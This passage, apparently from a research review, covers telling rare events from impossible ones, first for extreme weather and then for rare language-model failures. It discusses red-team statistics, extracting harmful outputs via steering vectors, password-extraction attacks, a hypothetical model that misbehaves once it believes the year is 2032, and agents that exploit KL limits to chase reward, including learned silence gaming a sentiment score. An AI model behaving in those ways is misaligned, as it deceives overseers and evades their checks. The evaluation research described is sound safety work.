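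Results also depend on the choice of reference data. Wessel and colleagues found that the physics-based ensemble predicted too few heat records, while Van Velthoven and colleagues found that it predicted the most extreme ones about eight times too often. The two studies looked at different kinds of record and used different reconstructions of the weather as the truth. Van Velthoven and colleagues show that changing only the reconstruction can reverse a ranking of models.

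Both studies define a record by place and month, so a record for January might be an ordinary temperature in May. They therefore don't test whether neural models can forecast something that has never happened anywhere. They do show that these models can forecast weather that breaks a local record, which is what most towns need.

Newer models also forecast the paths of cyclones better. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested three neural ensembles on 178 cyclones. The best, Google's FGN, gave the storm's actual position a higher probability than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble did for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could compare. Pressure and wind varied together in FGN's forecasts almost as closely as in the reference data. But for forecasts up to several days ahead, FGN's strongest winds were too weak, and those in ECMWF's ensemble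 were closer.

This improvement does not overturn the result of the withheld-cyclone experiment by Sun and colleagues. Chalumeau and colleagues chose storms with winds of at least 64 knots, the threshold for Category 1, and the models had trained on many such storms. In the earlier experiment, even the version trained without strong tropical cyclones predicted paths well. The weak winds may also come partly from the training data, because ERA5 underestimates the winds in cyclones. Testing whether newer designs can extrapolate would require repeating the experiment with a 2026 model.

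### Making storms that nobody has seen

If strong storms are missing from the record, researchers can try to generate them with a model. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) presents StormGen, which takes six hours of observed rainfall and generates many ways the storm might continue. A user can ask for a longer or more intense storm. In one test, StormGen generated 32 versions of each storm withheld from training, without being given the real storm's length or intensity. The paper also checks that the generated storms are not near-copies of training storms. As with the artificial residents of a simulated city, being new and looking realistic are good signs but do not prove that a storm is possible.

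In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) look for small changes that would have made a real storm much worse. Hurricane Fiona moved north over the Atlantic in 2022 and struck Canada. They asked whether it could have turned west towards the United States, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012. They used NeuralGCM, a weather model that combines physical equations with a neural network. They repeatedly adjusted the weather at the start of the forecast to bring the storm closer to a chosen point on the American coast and make it stronger there.

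After 1,000 rounds, the program had produced a storm with a central pressure of 919 hPa, compared with Sandy's 940 hPa. Most of the effect came from changes to the surrounding weather, not to the hurricane itself. The strength of the storm depends on how large the program's changes are allowed to be, and Hakim and Agrawal call that choice arbitrary. When the penalty on changes was five times as large, the pressure fell only to about 940 hPa, and with no penalty it fell to 896 hPa. The model was also too coarse to represent the core of a hurricane.

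The method can suggest that a storm is possible, but it can't measure how likely the storm is. When Hakim and Agrawal made 1,000 random changes of about the same size, none produced anything close to the new storm. In the altered forecast, the cold air that merged with the hurricane was about as cold as the record for that time of year at nearby weather stations. An emergency planner could use the storm in an exercise, but an insurer would also need an estimate of its likelihood to set a price.

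Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, estimate the probability of severe heatwaves by running 400 simulations of a summer in a simplified physical climate model. At regular intervals, a fast neural network forecasts which simulations are heading towards a severe heatwave. The program copies these and ends some of the others. It records how much it has favoured each simulation and corrects for this when it calculates how rare the heatwaves are.

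To check the results, they ran the climate model 50,000 times without this selection. The new method gave accurate estimates even for heatwaves that occur once in tens of thousands of years, while 400 ordinary simulations were accurate only for heatwaves as rare as about once in 50 years. The neural network alone gave wrong frequencies even for heatwaves that occur about once a decade. The ranges from extreme value theory contained the right answer but were up to four times as wide as the new method's.

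An older version of the method favoured simulations that were already hot, although current heat is a poor predictor of heat weeks later. Its estimates stopped rising for heatwaves rarer than about once in 100 years, which falsely suggested an upper limit. An apparent limit can therefore come from how researchers searched the simulations, as well as from a short record of real data. The new method avoids this mistake, but its probabilities describe the climate model, which may differ from the real climate.

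### What the equations add

A list of each year's highest temperature doesn't show why those days were hot. Physical equations describe how air moves and what heats or cools it, and they apply at temperatures above the record as well as below it.

Philip and colleagues and Bercos-Hickey and colleagues describe several sources of the heat in June 2021. The sun was near its highest point of the year. Air sank over the region and warmed by compression, and more air warmed as it flowed down the western slopes of the mountains. Moist air from the Pacific had brought extra heat, and drought had left little water in the soil to cool the ground by evaporation. The air pressure pattern was much less exceptional than the temperatures, since about 1% of earlier June and July days had a very similar one. A physical model can calculate how these influences combine even if they have never occurred together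 at such strength. According to Zhang and colleagues, forecast centres predicted the heatwave well several days ahead, although it was impossible according to the curve fitted to past maxima.

Physical models can also set their limits too low. They cannot represent every cloud or patch of soil, so they use approximations. The two regional models that Bercos-Hickey and colleagues used simulated a heatwave that was too cool, even though they started from that week's weather. McKinnon and Simpson report that in early studies, other climate and long-range forecasting models mostly failed to produce heat so far above normal so early in the summer. If researchers had treated those failures as proof, they would have called the heatwave impossible a second time.

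## If a model has never failed in testing, how rare are its failures?

Suppose a developer sends a language model 520 requests that it should refuse, and it refuses them all. A harmful answer might be impossible, or just too rare to appear in 520 attempts. The developer can settle part of the question without any data, because of how language models calculate probabilities.

### Why almost no output is impossible

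Language models give every token a positive probability because of a function called softmax. The model first calculates a score for each token. Softmax then raises e to the power of each score, which always gives a number above zero, and divides the results by their total. A token that scores 20 points below another is about 500 million times less likely, but still possible. (A computer may round an extremely small probability down to zero.)

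Other functions do give exact zeros. *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (2016) proposes one called sparsemax, which picks the set of probabilities closest to the scores. For scores of 2, 1.5 and 0, softmax gives 57%, 35% and 8%, while sparsemax gives 75%, 25% and 0%. But under the usual training method, the penalty is infinite if a model gives zero probability to a word that then appears. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, argue that language models therefore leave a little probability on every word.

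Developers can set some tokens' probabilities back to zero when the model writes. One common rule keeps only the k most probable tokens at each step, and another keeps the smallest set of top tokens that together reach a given probability, such as 95%. These rules also remove a lot of good text. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) checked five models against text written by people. Keeping the top ten tokens would have ruled out about 18% of the tokens people had used, and keeping the top 50 would have ruled out about 8%. Hewitt and colleagues give the example of a document that starts with "Donald". GPT-2 gives "Trump" a 96% probability of coming next, so the 95% rule excludes every other word, including "Duck".

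These rules depend on how probable a token is, not on whether it is harmful. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) points out that if a model gives a bad token more probability than a good one, no threshold can remove the bad token and keep the good one. A harmful answer can also consist entirely of tokens that pass the threshold.

A filter can make it impossible for a model to output a particular word, but there are many ways to express the same harmful information. Dutt (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, combined filters with safety training that changes the probabilities of a model's outputs without making any of them impossible. More filtering lowered the rate of harmful outputs, but the rate levelled off above zero for every model and type of filter tested. The developer with 520 refusals should therefore assume that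 the failure rate is low rather than zero.

### What a clean test is worth

By the rule of three, 520 refusals put the failure rate below about 1 in 174. How much they should change someone's mind depends on the failure rate that person was worried about. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares the hypothesis that harmful answers occur at a given rate with the hypothesis that they occur at half that rate. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, the 520 refusals are (0.99/0.995)<sup>520</sup>, or 0.07, times as likely at 1% as at 0.5%. Someone who began with even odds should now give the higher rate a probability of 7%. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77, and the probability of the higher rate falls only from 50% to 44%.

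The table shows how many independent requests, all refused, a tester would need for different conclusions:

| Conclusion | Harm rate of 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of this rate, against half of it, fall by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A model with this rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
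| Odds fall by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds fall by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The eight public test sets that Kaur examined have between 250 and 2,100 items. At a harm rate of 1 in 100, the largest set is big enough for every conclusion in the table. At 1 in 1,000, it is big enough only for the first, and at lower rates it can provide only an upper limit on the harm rate. The largest set is also a multiple-choice test of knowledge, so it doesn't show what a model would write if someone asked it for help with something harmful.

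The requests in a test set are often variations on a few templates, so they aren't independent. If each template has 25 variations and the correlation between their results is 0.1, the standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4. The 520 refusals would then provide about as much information as 150 independent ones.

Skilled testers can learn more from fewer attempts. Suppose a team would break 90% of dangerous models but only 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails to break a model, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. At a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, a fixed test set would need about 4,400 requests to reduce the odds as much. If the team would also break 85% of acceptable models, failing to break a model would reduce the odds by only a third. Kaur invented these percentages for illustration, and developers rarely publish the real ones. A clean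 result is also weaker evidence if the model behaves better when it notices a test.

Popular models answer so many queries that even failure rates too low to show up in testing matter. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a model that is likely to comply with a harmful request on one prompt in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, while ten billion prompts from users would contain about a hundred.

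### Forecasting the worst query

Even when a test query doesn't produce a harmful answer, its probability of producing one can show how close it came. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this the query's elicitation probability. They use the highest values in a small test to forecast the highest value among many more queries.

They first convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. They then take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line:

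ln(share of queries with a higher score) = aψ + b

Here a is negative, since fewer queries have higher scores. To forecast the worst of n queries, Jones and colleagues find the score at which this share is 1/n and convert it back into a probability. A tail of this shape is called a Gumbel tail, and it corresponds to the extreme value curve with ξ = 0, which has no upper endpoint. Jones and colleagues assume that ξ is 0, while the heatwave researchers estimated it from the data.

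If the line is right, each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides −ln p by the same amount. Here is an invented example in which it divides by two, so the number of zeros in the odds halves:

| Number of queries | Chance that the worst query produces a failure |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 3 |

A developer who tried 1,000 of these queries once each would usually see no failures. But 100,000 queries would typically include one that fails about a third of the time.

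Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how likely the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries was to produce a failure. In their main experiments, a failure meant that the model produced one fixed sentence containing information about a dangerous substance. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and was too low 72% of the time.

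If the 72% and the 1.7 describe the same set of forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. A developer with only one test set can't tell whether its own forecast is one of the bad ones.

A model can also give harmful information without using the fixed sentence. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues generated at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and checked them for a keyword. The average forecast error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. But a few hundred answers per query are only enough to measure fairly common failures, so these forecasts were probably easier.

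### Measuring the risk of one query

Forecasts of this kind need the failure probability of each test query, and measuring it by generating answers takes a lot of compute. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose its most probable token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it produced 10,000 random answers to each request, 74% of the requests led to at least one harmful answer. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

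They used importance sampling to avoid generating so many answers. This method makes the rare event more common and then corrects for the change. They made an unsafe version of each model by adding a vector to its activations, much as Lepori and colleagues pushed models towards impossible sentences. They then sampled answers from the unsafe version and weighted each harmful one by how much less likely the original model was to write it. If the probability of an answer is 1 in 100 for the unsafe version and 1 in a million for the original, the answer counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure.

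This works only if the unsafe version can produce every harmful answer that the original can. Softmax guarantees this in principle, but sampling from only the top tokens could break that guarantee. With 1,000 answers per query, the estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary answers. The method can also produce estimates far too low to check this way, such as 5 in a trillion for one request to the model Phi-4.

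That request asked for ways to demean someone. Angell and colleagues had another model reword it 25 times, without trying to trick Phi-4. The estimate for the most harmful wording was 1.5 in 1,000, about 300 million times higher than for the original. Rewording also changed the estimates for many other requests by several orders of magnitude. A tester who measures one wording precisely may therefore learn little about what happens when users ask the same thing in their own words.

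Angell and colleagues also tested whether the estimates could predict the risk of unseen queries. If F is the share of test queries with a failure probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is 1 − F<sup>n</sup>. They used a random 30% of their 7,725 queries (25 wordings for each of 309 requests) to predict the risk of the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate.

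This was a much easier task than the one Jones and colleagues attempted, because the unseen set was little more than twice the size of the test set. Angell and colleagues also seem to have split the wordings at random rather than by request. If so, the chance that a given request had no wording in the test set was 0.7<sup>25</sup>, or about 1 in 7,500. Nearly every "unseen" query would then have been a new wording of a request that the test had covered.

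### Making a model easier to forecast

Schwarzer and Niekum tried the Gumbel forecast on real prompts marked as toxic. They counted a reply as a failure if it began with an offensive word. For all eleven models they tested, the forecast underestimated the worst prompt's probability of producing such a reply.

The paper traces the forecast errors to several causes. Some of the error is due to chance, because a different sample of test queries would have given a different line. The true scores may also follow a curve instead of a line. Finally, real use may include a rare kind of query that the test lacks. The line then describes only the common kinds, and the forecast can be far too low.

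In a password game, Schwarzer and Niekum told a model to keep a password secret and sent it prompts that tried to extract it. About 0.3% of the prompts came from a program that searched for especially effective attacks. A test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, while a test of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the scores of the ordinary prompts carry little information about the scores of these attacks, no method that uses only the ordinary prompts can predict the worst case.

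Schwarzer and Niekum therefore changed the model instead of the forecasting method. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a larger set that represented real use. They used the smaller set to forecast the worst scores in the larger one, and trained the model to reduce the forecast error. For passwords not used in training, the squared error fell by a factor of about 60, so a typical error became about an eighth as large. Training the model only to leak less reduced the squared error by a factor of less than six.

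A model can also become easier to forecast by becoming more dangerous. In one experiment without safeguards, forecasts improved, but the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main method avoids this by discarding any part of the training signal that would raise a prompt's risk. With this restriction, the highest chance of a leak fell by about 40 orders of magnitude.

On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2, and forecasts improved for 33 of 40 sets of prompts. But the method needs a large set of prompts during training, and Schwarzer and Niekum tested it only on new prompts of the kinds it had trained on. They also warn that a model might lower its risk scores without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply. They checked one set of models for such leaks and found none.

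### Looking for rare inputs

Importance sampling can also make rare inputs more common. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied three small models that read random strings of tokens and always chose the most probable next token. They treated one token, such as "tree", as the failure. These failures had probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, which they measured by running each model on about four billion inputs. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so ordinary sampling would usually have found no failures.

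Importance sampling gave the best estimates. Wu and Hilton changed the input tokens in ways that made the failure more likely, then corrected for how unusual the new inputs were. Another method estimated the probability without finding a failure. It split the model's activations for each input into two parts, then combined every first part with every second part. Treating the two parts as independent turned 65,536 runs into about four billion artificial ones. This method did better than ordinary sampling.

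However, importance sampling can't help if nobody can find an input that causes the failure. Suppose a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, a code that is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. Nobody could find an input that produces a chosen code, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate, because all codes are about equally likely.

*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives a more worrying example of a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could show it newspapers with false dates, but it might notice mistakes, since nobody knows who will be president in 2032. They could instead generate newspapers with random names and details, a few of which might be convincing. Suppose the model relies on three checks, and a random newspaper has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing each one. If the checks are independent,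 someone who could see them inside the model could estimate the chance of passing all three at one in a billion, without finding a newspaper that does.

The Alignment Research Center, where Hilton works, wants to develop such methods. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to use them to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and train the model until the estimate is acceptably low.

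So far, its best results are for simple networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) start with the distribution of inputs and calculate how each layer changes its average, spread and finer details of its shape, without running the network on any input. They prove that, for a sufficiently wide network, this method can estimate the average output as accurately as sampling in much less time. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, it also sometimes estimated the probabilities of rare outputs to within 30% when they were 100 times too rare for sampling. For example, with the computing power needed for 10,000 samples, it could estimate a probability of one in a million.

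Random networks are untrained, and the method doesn't handle the structure that training creates. Language models have billions of parameters, but the Alignment Research Center says in *AlgZoo* that matching the accuracy of random sampling would be a major breakthrough even for a trained network with 432.

### Queries outside the test

All these estimates depend on the distribution of queries that the tester chose. Suppose one real query in 10,000 is in an uncommon language, in which the model fails half the time, and every test query is in English. A million real queries would include about 100 in that language, which would lead to about 50 failures, but ten million English test queries might produce none. A Gumbel forecast would estimate only the risk from English queries, and importance sampling over English queries would never produce one in the other language.

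Queries in the uncommon language are structural zeros in that test, meaning they had no chance of being sampled. If the testers had sampled from all languages and missed this one by chance, a larger sample or importance sampling could find it.

Kaur shows that finding no failures on one distribution puts no upper limit on the failure rate under another, unless the tester has a reason to think the two are related. Kaur also compared two well-known sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries. By two measures of similarity, requests within a test set were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. But most real queries are ordinary, so the test sets might still resemble what attackers send. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

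Jones and colleagues assumed that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, but noted that attackers may change their queries in response to the model. When Schwarzer and Niekum dropped this assumption in the password game, by testing only the mildest kind of attack and forecasting the others, the squared error rose from 3.1 to 13.8. Their training corrected most of this increase, but it used samples of the stronger attacks. They also proved that two almost identical distributions can have very different worst cases if the number of queries is large enough.

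Wu and Hilton suggest using a distribution wide enough to include any input a model might receive. This could reveal that a failure is possible, but not how often it would happen in real use. Developers could also keep measuring failure probabilities after release, as Jones and colleagues propose, and update the forecast as users' queries change. The forecast would then cover kinds of query the testers had not thought of, but only after users had begun to send them.

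## How should an agent act when it cannot tell impossible from rare?

A developer who releases a model after a test finds no failures has to act without knowing whether failures are impossible or just rare. The standard rule in decision theory is to prepare for a bad outcome if its probability times the loss it would cause is greater than the loss from preparing. The developer can use this rule without knowing whether the outcome is possible, but still needs a probability for it. After repeated tests without the outcome, that probability depends mostly on the prior.

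### What preparing is worth

Suppose a pharmacist has supplied a drug to 3,000 patients, and none had a certain severe reaction. A £1 test would show in advance whether a patient will react. An unexpected reaction would do £200,000 of harm, so the test is worth buying if the chance of a reaction is above 1 in 200,000.

| How the pharmacist sets the chance of a reaction | Chance for the next patient | Expected loss without the test | Patients without a reaction before the test stops being worth £1 |
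|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds that it is possible, uniform prior | 1 in 9 million | £0.02 | 450 |
| Even odds that it is possible, Beta(0.1, 1) prior | 1 in 100,000 | £2 | 5,700 |
| 95% upper limit, used as if it were the rate | 1 in 1,000 | £200 | 600,000 |

The pharmacist should skip the test under the uniform prior and buy it under the other prior, even though the data from the 3,000 patients are the same. The £200 is based on the upper limit of the rate, not an estimate of it, so it is not a true expected loss. A pharmacist who used it would pay up to 100 times as much for the test as the Beta(0.1, 1) prior justifies.

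If nobody knows enough about similar drugs to choose between the priors, a designer might prefer an agent whose choices depend less on exact probabilities.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent of this kind. It learns from experience which actions bring reward (reinforcement learning). It has a large set of world models and uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each. Before it acts, it lists the models from most to least probable until their probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 95%, and ignores the rest. It then scores each plan by its expected reward in the listed model where that plan does worst, and chooses the plan with the highest score.

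Suppose plan A would earn 8 in every listed model, while plan B would earn 10 in most of them and 0 in one. The agent chooses plan A whether the model where B earns 0 has a probability of 40% or 0.4%. The prior still matters because it affects which models are listed.

A pessimistic agent would rarely try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, such as a person, who can act in its place. The agent estimates how well the mentor might do. It hands control to the mentor if this estimate exceeds its own worst case by a random margin, or if every plan open to it has a worst case of zero.

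Their main safety theorem is that, for any event that has never happened, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, not be the first to cause it. The designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it.

The proof pairs the true model of the world with a twin that is identical until the event happens, after which all rewards are zero forever. Before the event, the two models make the same predictions, so no amount of data can make the twin less probable relative to the true model. If the twin is on the agent's list of models, any plan that causes the event has a worst case of zero, so the agent will choose another plan or hand over to the mentor.

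The agent has to be extremely pessimistic to keep the twin on the list. Let β be the share of belief that the list covers, w the prior probability of the true model, and c the twin's prior probability divided by w. The chance that the agent ever causes the event first is at most

(1 − β)/(c × w)

If w is 1% and c is one in a thousand, the twin starts with a probability of 1 in 100,000. To keep the risk below 1%, the list must leave out no more than one ten-millionth of the agent's belief. The twin could then drop off the list only if misleading data cut the agent's belief in the true model to a hundredth of its starting value, and the chance of that is at most 1%. Having the mentor make every decision at first would help, because the agent would usually become more confident in the true model before acting on its own.

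The theorem requires that the true world be among the agent's models and that real rewards always stay above some minimum greater than zero. The models must also be able to check, without too much computation, whether the event has happened. The agent can run only with a very simple set of models. The guarantee doesn't cover the mentor's actions. Once an event has happened, even through the mentor's mistake, the guarantee no longer rules out the agent causing that event again.

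Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that its chance of asking for help falls towards zero, but they give no limit on how long this takes. The safety theorem applies to useful events that have never happened before as well as to disasters, so a sufficiently pessimistic delivery robot would probably leave its first trip in a lift to the mentor.

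### Optimism about the unknown

The same mathematics can make an agent seek out what it has never tried. *R-MAX* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) starts the agent with a model in which every action in every situation earns the highest possible reward. The agent chooses the best plan under this model and corrects the model as it observes what happens. If a robot using this method tries a new corridor and finds a dead end, it loses some time and learns not to use that corridor.

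MOReL, a 2020 method for offline reinforcement learning, makes the opposite assumption. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of records and cannot try anything during training. MOReL trains several models on the records and treats a situation as unknown when their predictions differ widely. In its planning model, any action that leads to an unknown situation ends the task with a large penalty, so the robot would stay out of the untried corridor.

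Each assumption suits its own setting. R-MAX can test its optimism by trying unknown situations, which then become known. An offline learner that assumed the best about unknown situations would plan to seek them out, and nothing in its records could correct it. But MOReL's existing records can't correct its pessimism either. If the corridor is a useful shortcut, the robot will keep treating a sampling zero as a structural one until somebody adds new records.

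### Staying close to a trusted person

Another cautious approach is to reward an agent for results but keep its behaviour close to that of someone trustworthy. Developers commonly do something similar when they turn a base model, which only predicts text, into a chat model. They train the model to earn reward but limit how much its behaviour can differ from the base model's.

The usual measure of distance is the KL divergence. It is the natural logarithm of the agent's probability for an action divided by the base model's, averaged over the actions the agent takes. If the agent always takes an action that the base model would take once in 1,000 times, the distance is ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. If the base model gives the action a probability of exactly zero, the distance is infinite, so no finite limit would allow it.

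The limit therefore works very differently for impossible actions and rare ones, but an imitator can mistake an impossible action for a rare one. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can defeat the limit. Suppose a careful pharmacist would never supply ten times the right dose, but an imitator that hasn't seen enough to rule this out gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000. An agent that behaved exactly like the imitator would be at zero distance from it but at infinite distance from the real pharmacist.

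An agent that seeks reward can do something worse than copy the imitator's mistakes. The main theorem by Cohen and colleagues is about an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every program that might be producing the person's actions and gives shorter programs more weight. One of these programs might describe the person well but also contain an instruction to pursue reward regardless of the consequences after some event that has never happened, such as the first order placed on a leap day. Until that event happens, this program fits the person's record as well as the same program without the instruction.

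If the extra instruction takes 20 bits to write, the altered program has about a millionth of the weight of the original, however long the record is. When the event happens, the agent can start acting as the altered program would. The resulting KL divergence is at most about 20 bits, or 14 nats, in total for the rest of the agent's life. A total limit of 14 nats would therefore not prevent the switch, even if the real person would never behave that way.

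More training data barely helps. It will include some simple events that had never happened before, but others will remain, and the theorem applies to any of them. Cohen and colleagues prove that as the data increases, the length of the shortest description of any such remaining event grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit.

No real system is an ideal imitator, and the theorem shows only that a bad policy exists within the limit, not that training would find it. Cohen and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with Mixtral, a language model from Mistral. The agent played a teacher, and Mixtral played the student. Another program scored how positive the student's replies sounded, and this score was the agent's reward. Over an entire conversation, the agent could move at most 10 or 20 nats from Mixtral's predictions of what a teacher would say.

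The agents learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half of the maximum reward, and silence left room for many such replies. Most of the divergence from Mixtral's predictions came at the start, because after a few empty turns Mixtral also predicted more of them. The agent allowed 20 nats of divergence also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for even more empty replies. GPT-3.5, used as a judge, rated ordinary Mixtral's teaching above that of the 20-nat agents 89% of the time.

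A distance of 10 nats corresponds to odds of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence in even one real conversation in 22,000. If they are right, the agents were further from real teachers than from the model of teachers. In longer conversations with the same total limit, the agents were silent at least as often, so the average distance per word can be low even when behaviour has changed completely.

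The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that an agent can push a language model into a simple pattern with little penalty. But silence is simple whether or not it earns reward, whereas in the theorem the bad behaviour is easy to describe because it is the best way to earn reward. The experiment also used an old model, Mixtral, and involved no danger to anyone.

### An imitator that asks

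As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues suggest holding the agent close to a different kind of imitator, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, had designed earlier. It considers several plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks the person to act with the probability that is left over. Here is an invented example with two equally plausible models of a pharmacist:

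| Action | Model A | Model B | Ordinary Bayesian imitator | Imitator that asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply the usual dose | 70% | 60% | 65% | 60% |
| Supply half the dose | 30% | 35% | 32.5% | 30% |
| Supply ten times the dose | 0% | 5% | 2.5% | 0% |
| Ask the pharmacist | – | – | – | 10% |

If the true model of the pharmacist is among those the imitator considers, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the pharmacist would. An action the pharmacist would never take therefore gets probability zero, and an agent held close to this imitator cannot take it. The imitator will also exclude some rare actions that the pharmacist would take. The agent can make up for this by asking the pharmacist, who can still choose them.

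In a toy example from the 2022 paper, the imitator sends restaurant recommendations to three clients of a travel agency, who leave if the recommendations stop matching their tastes. Over 32,768 steps, it asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client left in any of 20 runs. Those requests amount to 1.5% of the steps but about 4% of the recommendations, because in most steps no client wanted one.

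The mathematical guarantee is far weaker. It limits the sum over all time of the cube of the probability of asking. If all the models in the toy example start with equal weight, that limit is about 10<sup>50</sup>, which is too large to constrain the probability of asking during the first 32,768 steps. The guarantee also requires the true model of the person to be in the imitator's set, which Cohen and colleagues consider unrealistic in many settings.

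Nobody yet knows how to build a good approximation for a language model. A developer could train several models and take the lowest probability any of them gives. But if all of them missed the same possibility, their estimates would agree and the system would not ask for help.

### Reading a ban into an absence

The pharmacist in the table never supplies ten times the dose, presumably because it would be dangerous, but people also leave many things undone for other reasons. Constraint inference tries to work out which actions are forbidden from a person's behaviour. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) assumes that the learner already knows the person's goal, such as taking a short route. The learner calculates which routes people would probably take if nothing were forbidden, then looks for bans that would explain why people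 didn't take them.

The calculation is the same as for any other event missing from the data. If 30% of sensible routes would cross a certain square, the chance that ten people all avoid it without a ban is 0.7<sup>10</sup>, or about 3%. A ban makes those ten routes about 35 times more probable. If only one sensible route in 1,000 would cross the square, a ban makes the ten routes just 1% more probable, so they are almost no evidence of a ban.

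Even a 1% improvement in fit would favour a ban, though. If a learner can choose any set of bans, the best explanation forbids everything that nobody did. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding one ban at a time, starting with the one that explains most, and stopping when the next would improve the fit too little.

The test used a simulated grid and 100 routes from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right. One of the forbidden actions was a diagonal move up and to the left. The method didn't detect that ban, because the move leads away from the goal and routes would rarely include it even if it were allowed. This is statistically reasonable, but a robot that used the resulting list to travel to the top-left corner would have every reason to make the forbidden move.

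The method made the opposite mistake with real people. Sixteen volunteers walked around an obstacle on a floor divided into one-foot squares. The method found the obstacle but also marked three squares outside it as forbidden. People could have stepped on those squares but hadn't needed to. In the simulation, these errors became rarer as the number of routes grew.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that different sets of bans can account for the same behaviour equally well. Researchers often prefer the smallest set, which avoids needless bans but leaves out real ones that the person being observed never had reason to break.

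A person might also avoid something that is allowed but carries a penalty. Suppose a short route is worth 10 and a long one 9, and an expert always takes the long one. The short route might be forbidden, or it might have a hidden penalty of 2. If roadworks then reduce the value of the long route to 7, a learner that inferred a ban will still take it, while one that inferred a penalty will switch to the short route, which it values at 8. Liu and colleagues use an example like this to show that bans and penalties carry over differently to new situations.

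Learners could separate these explanations more easily if they saw what happens when someone breaks a rule, but collecting such data can be dangerous. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, use only safe demonstrations. Their program learns how a robot moves, makes small random changes to an expert's actions, and predicts the results. If a changed version would have earned more reward, the program treats it as forbidden, since otherwise the expert would presumably have done it.

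In four simulated mazes, the forbidden areas the program inferred overlapped with the real ones by 71% on average (the shared area divided by the total area covered by either). An earlier method scored 43%, even though it had extra data that could include violations. On five simulated robots, the program led to 35–97% fewer violations than the earlier method. It was still far from reliable, because robots that used its maps in the mazes spent 4–9% of their time in forbidden areas. Some of those violations happened because the steering cut corners, which it did even with a perfect map.

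Zhang and colleagues prove that the inference is correct if the expert's behaviour is the best possible and the predictions are accurate. If the expert doesn't know about a shortcut, the program will wrongly mark it as forbidden. The program can also miss bans on actions that would have earned less than the expert's, because the expert had no reason to take them even if they were allowed.

### When caution costs too much

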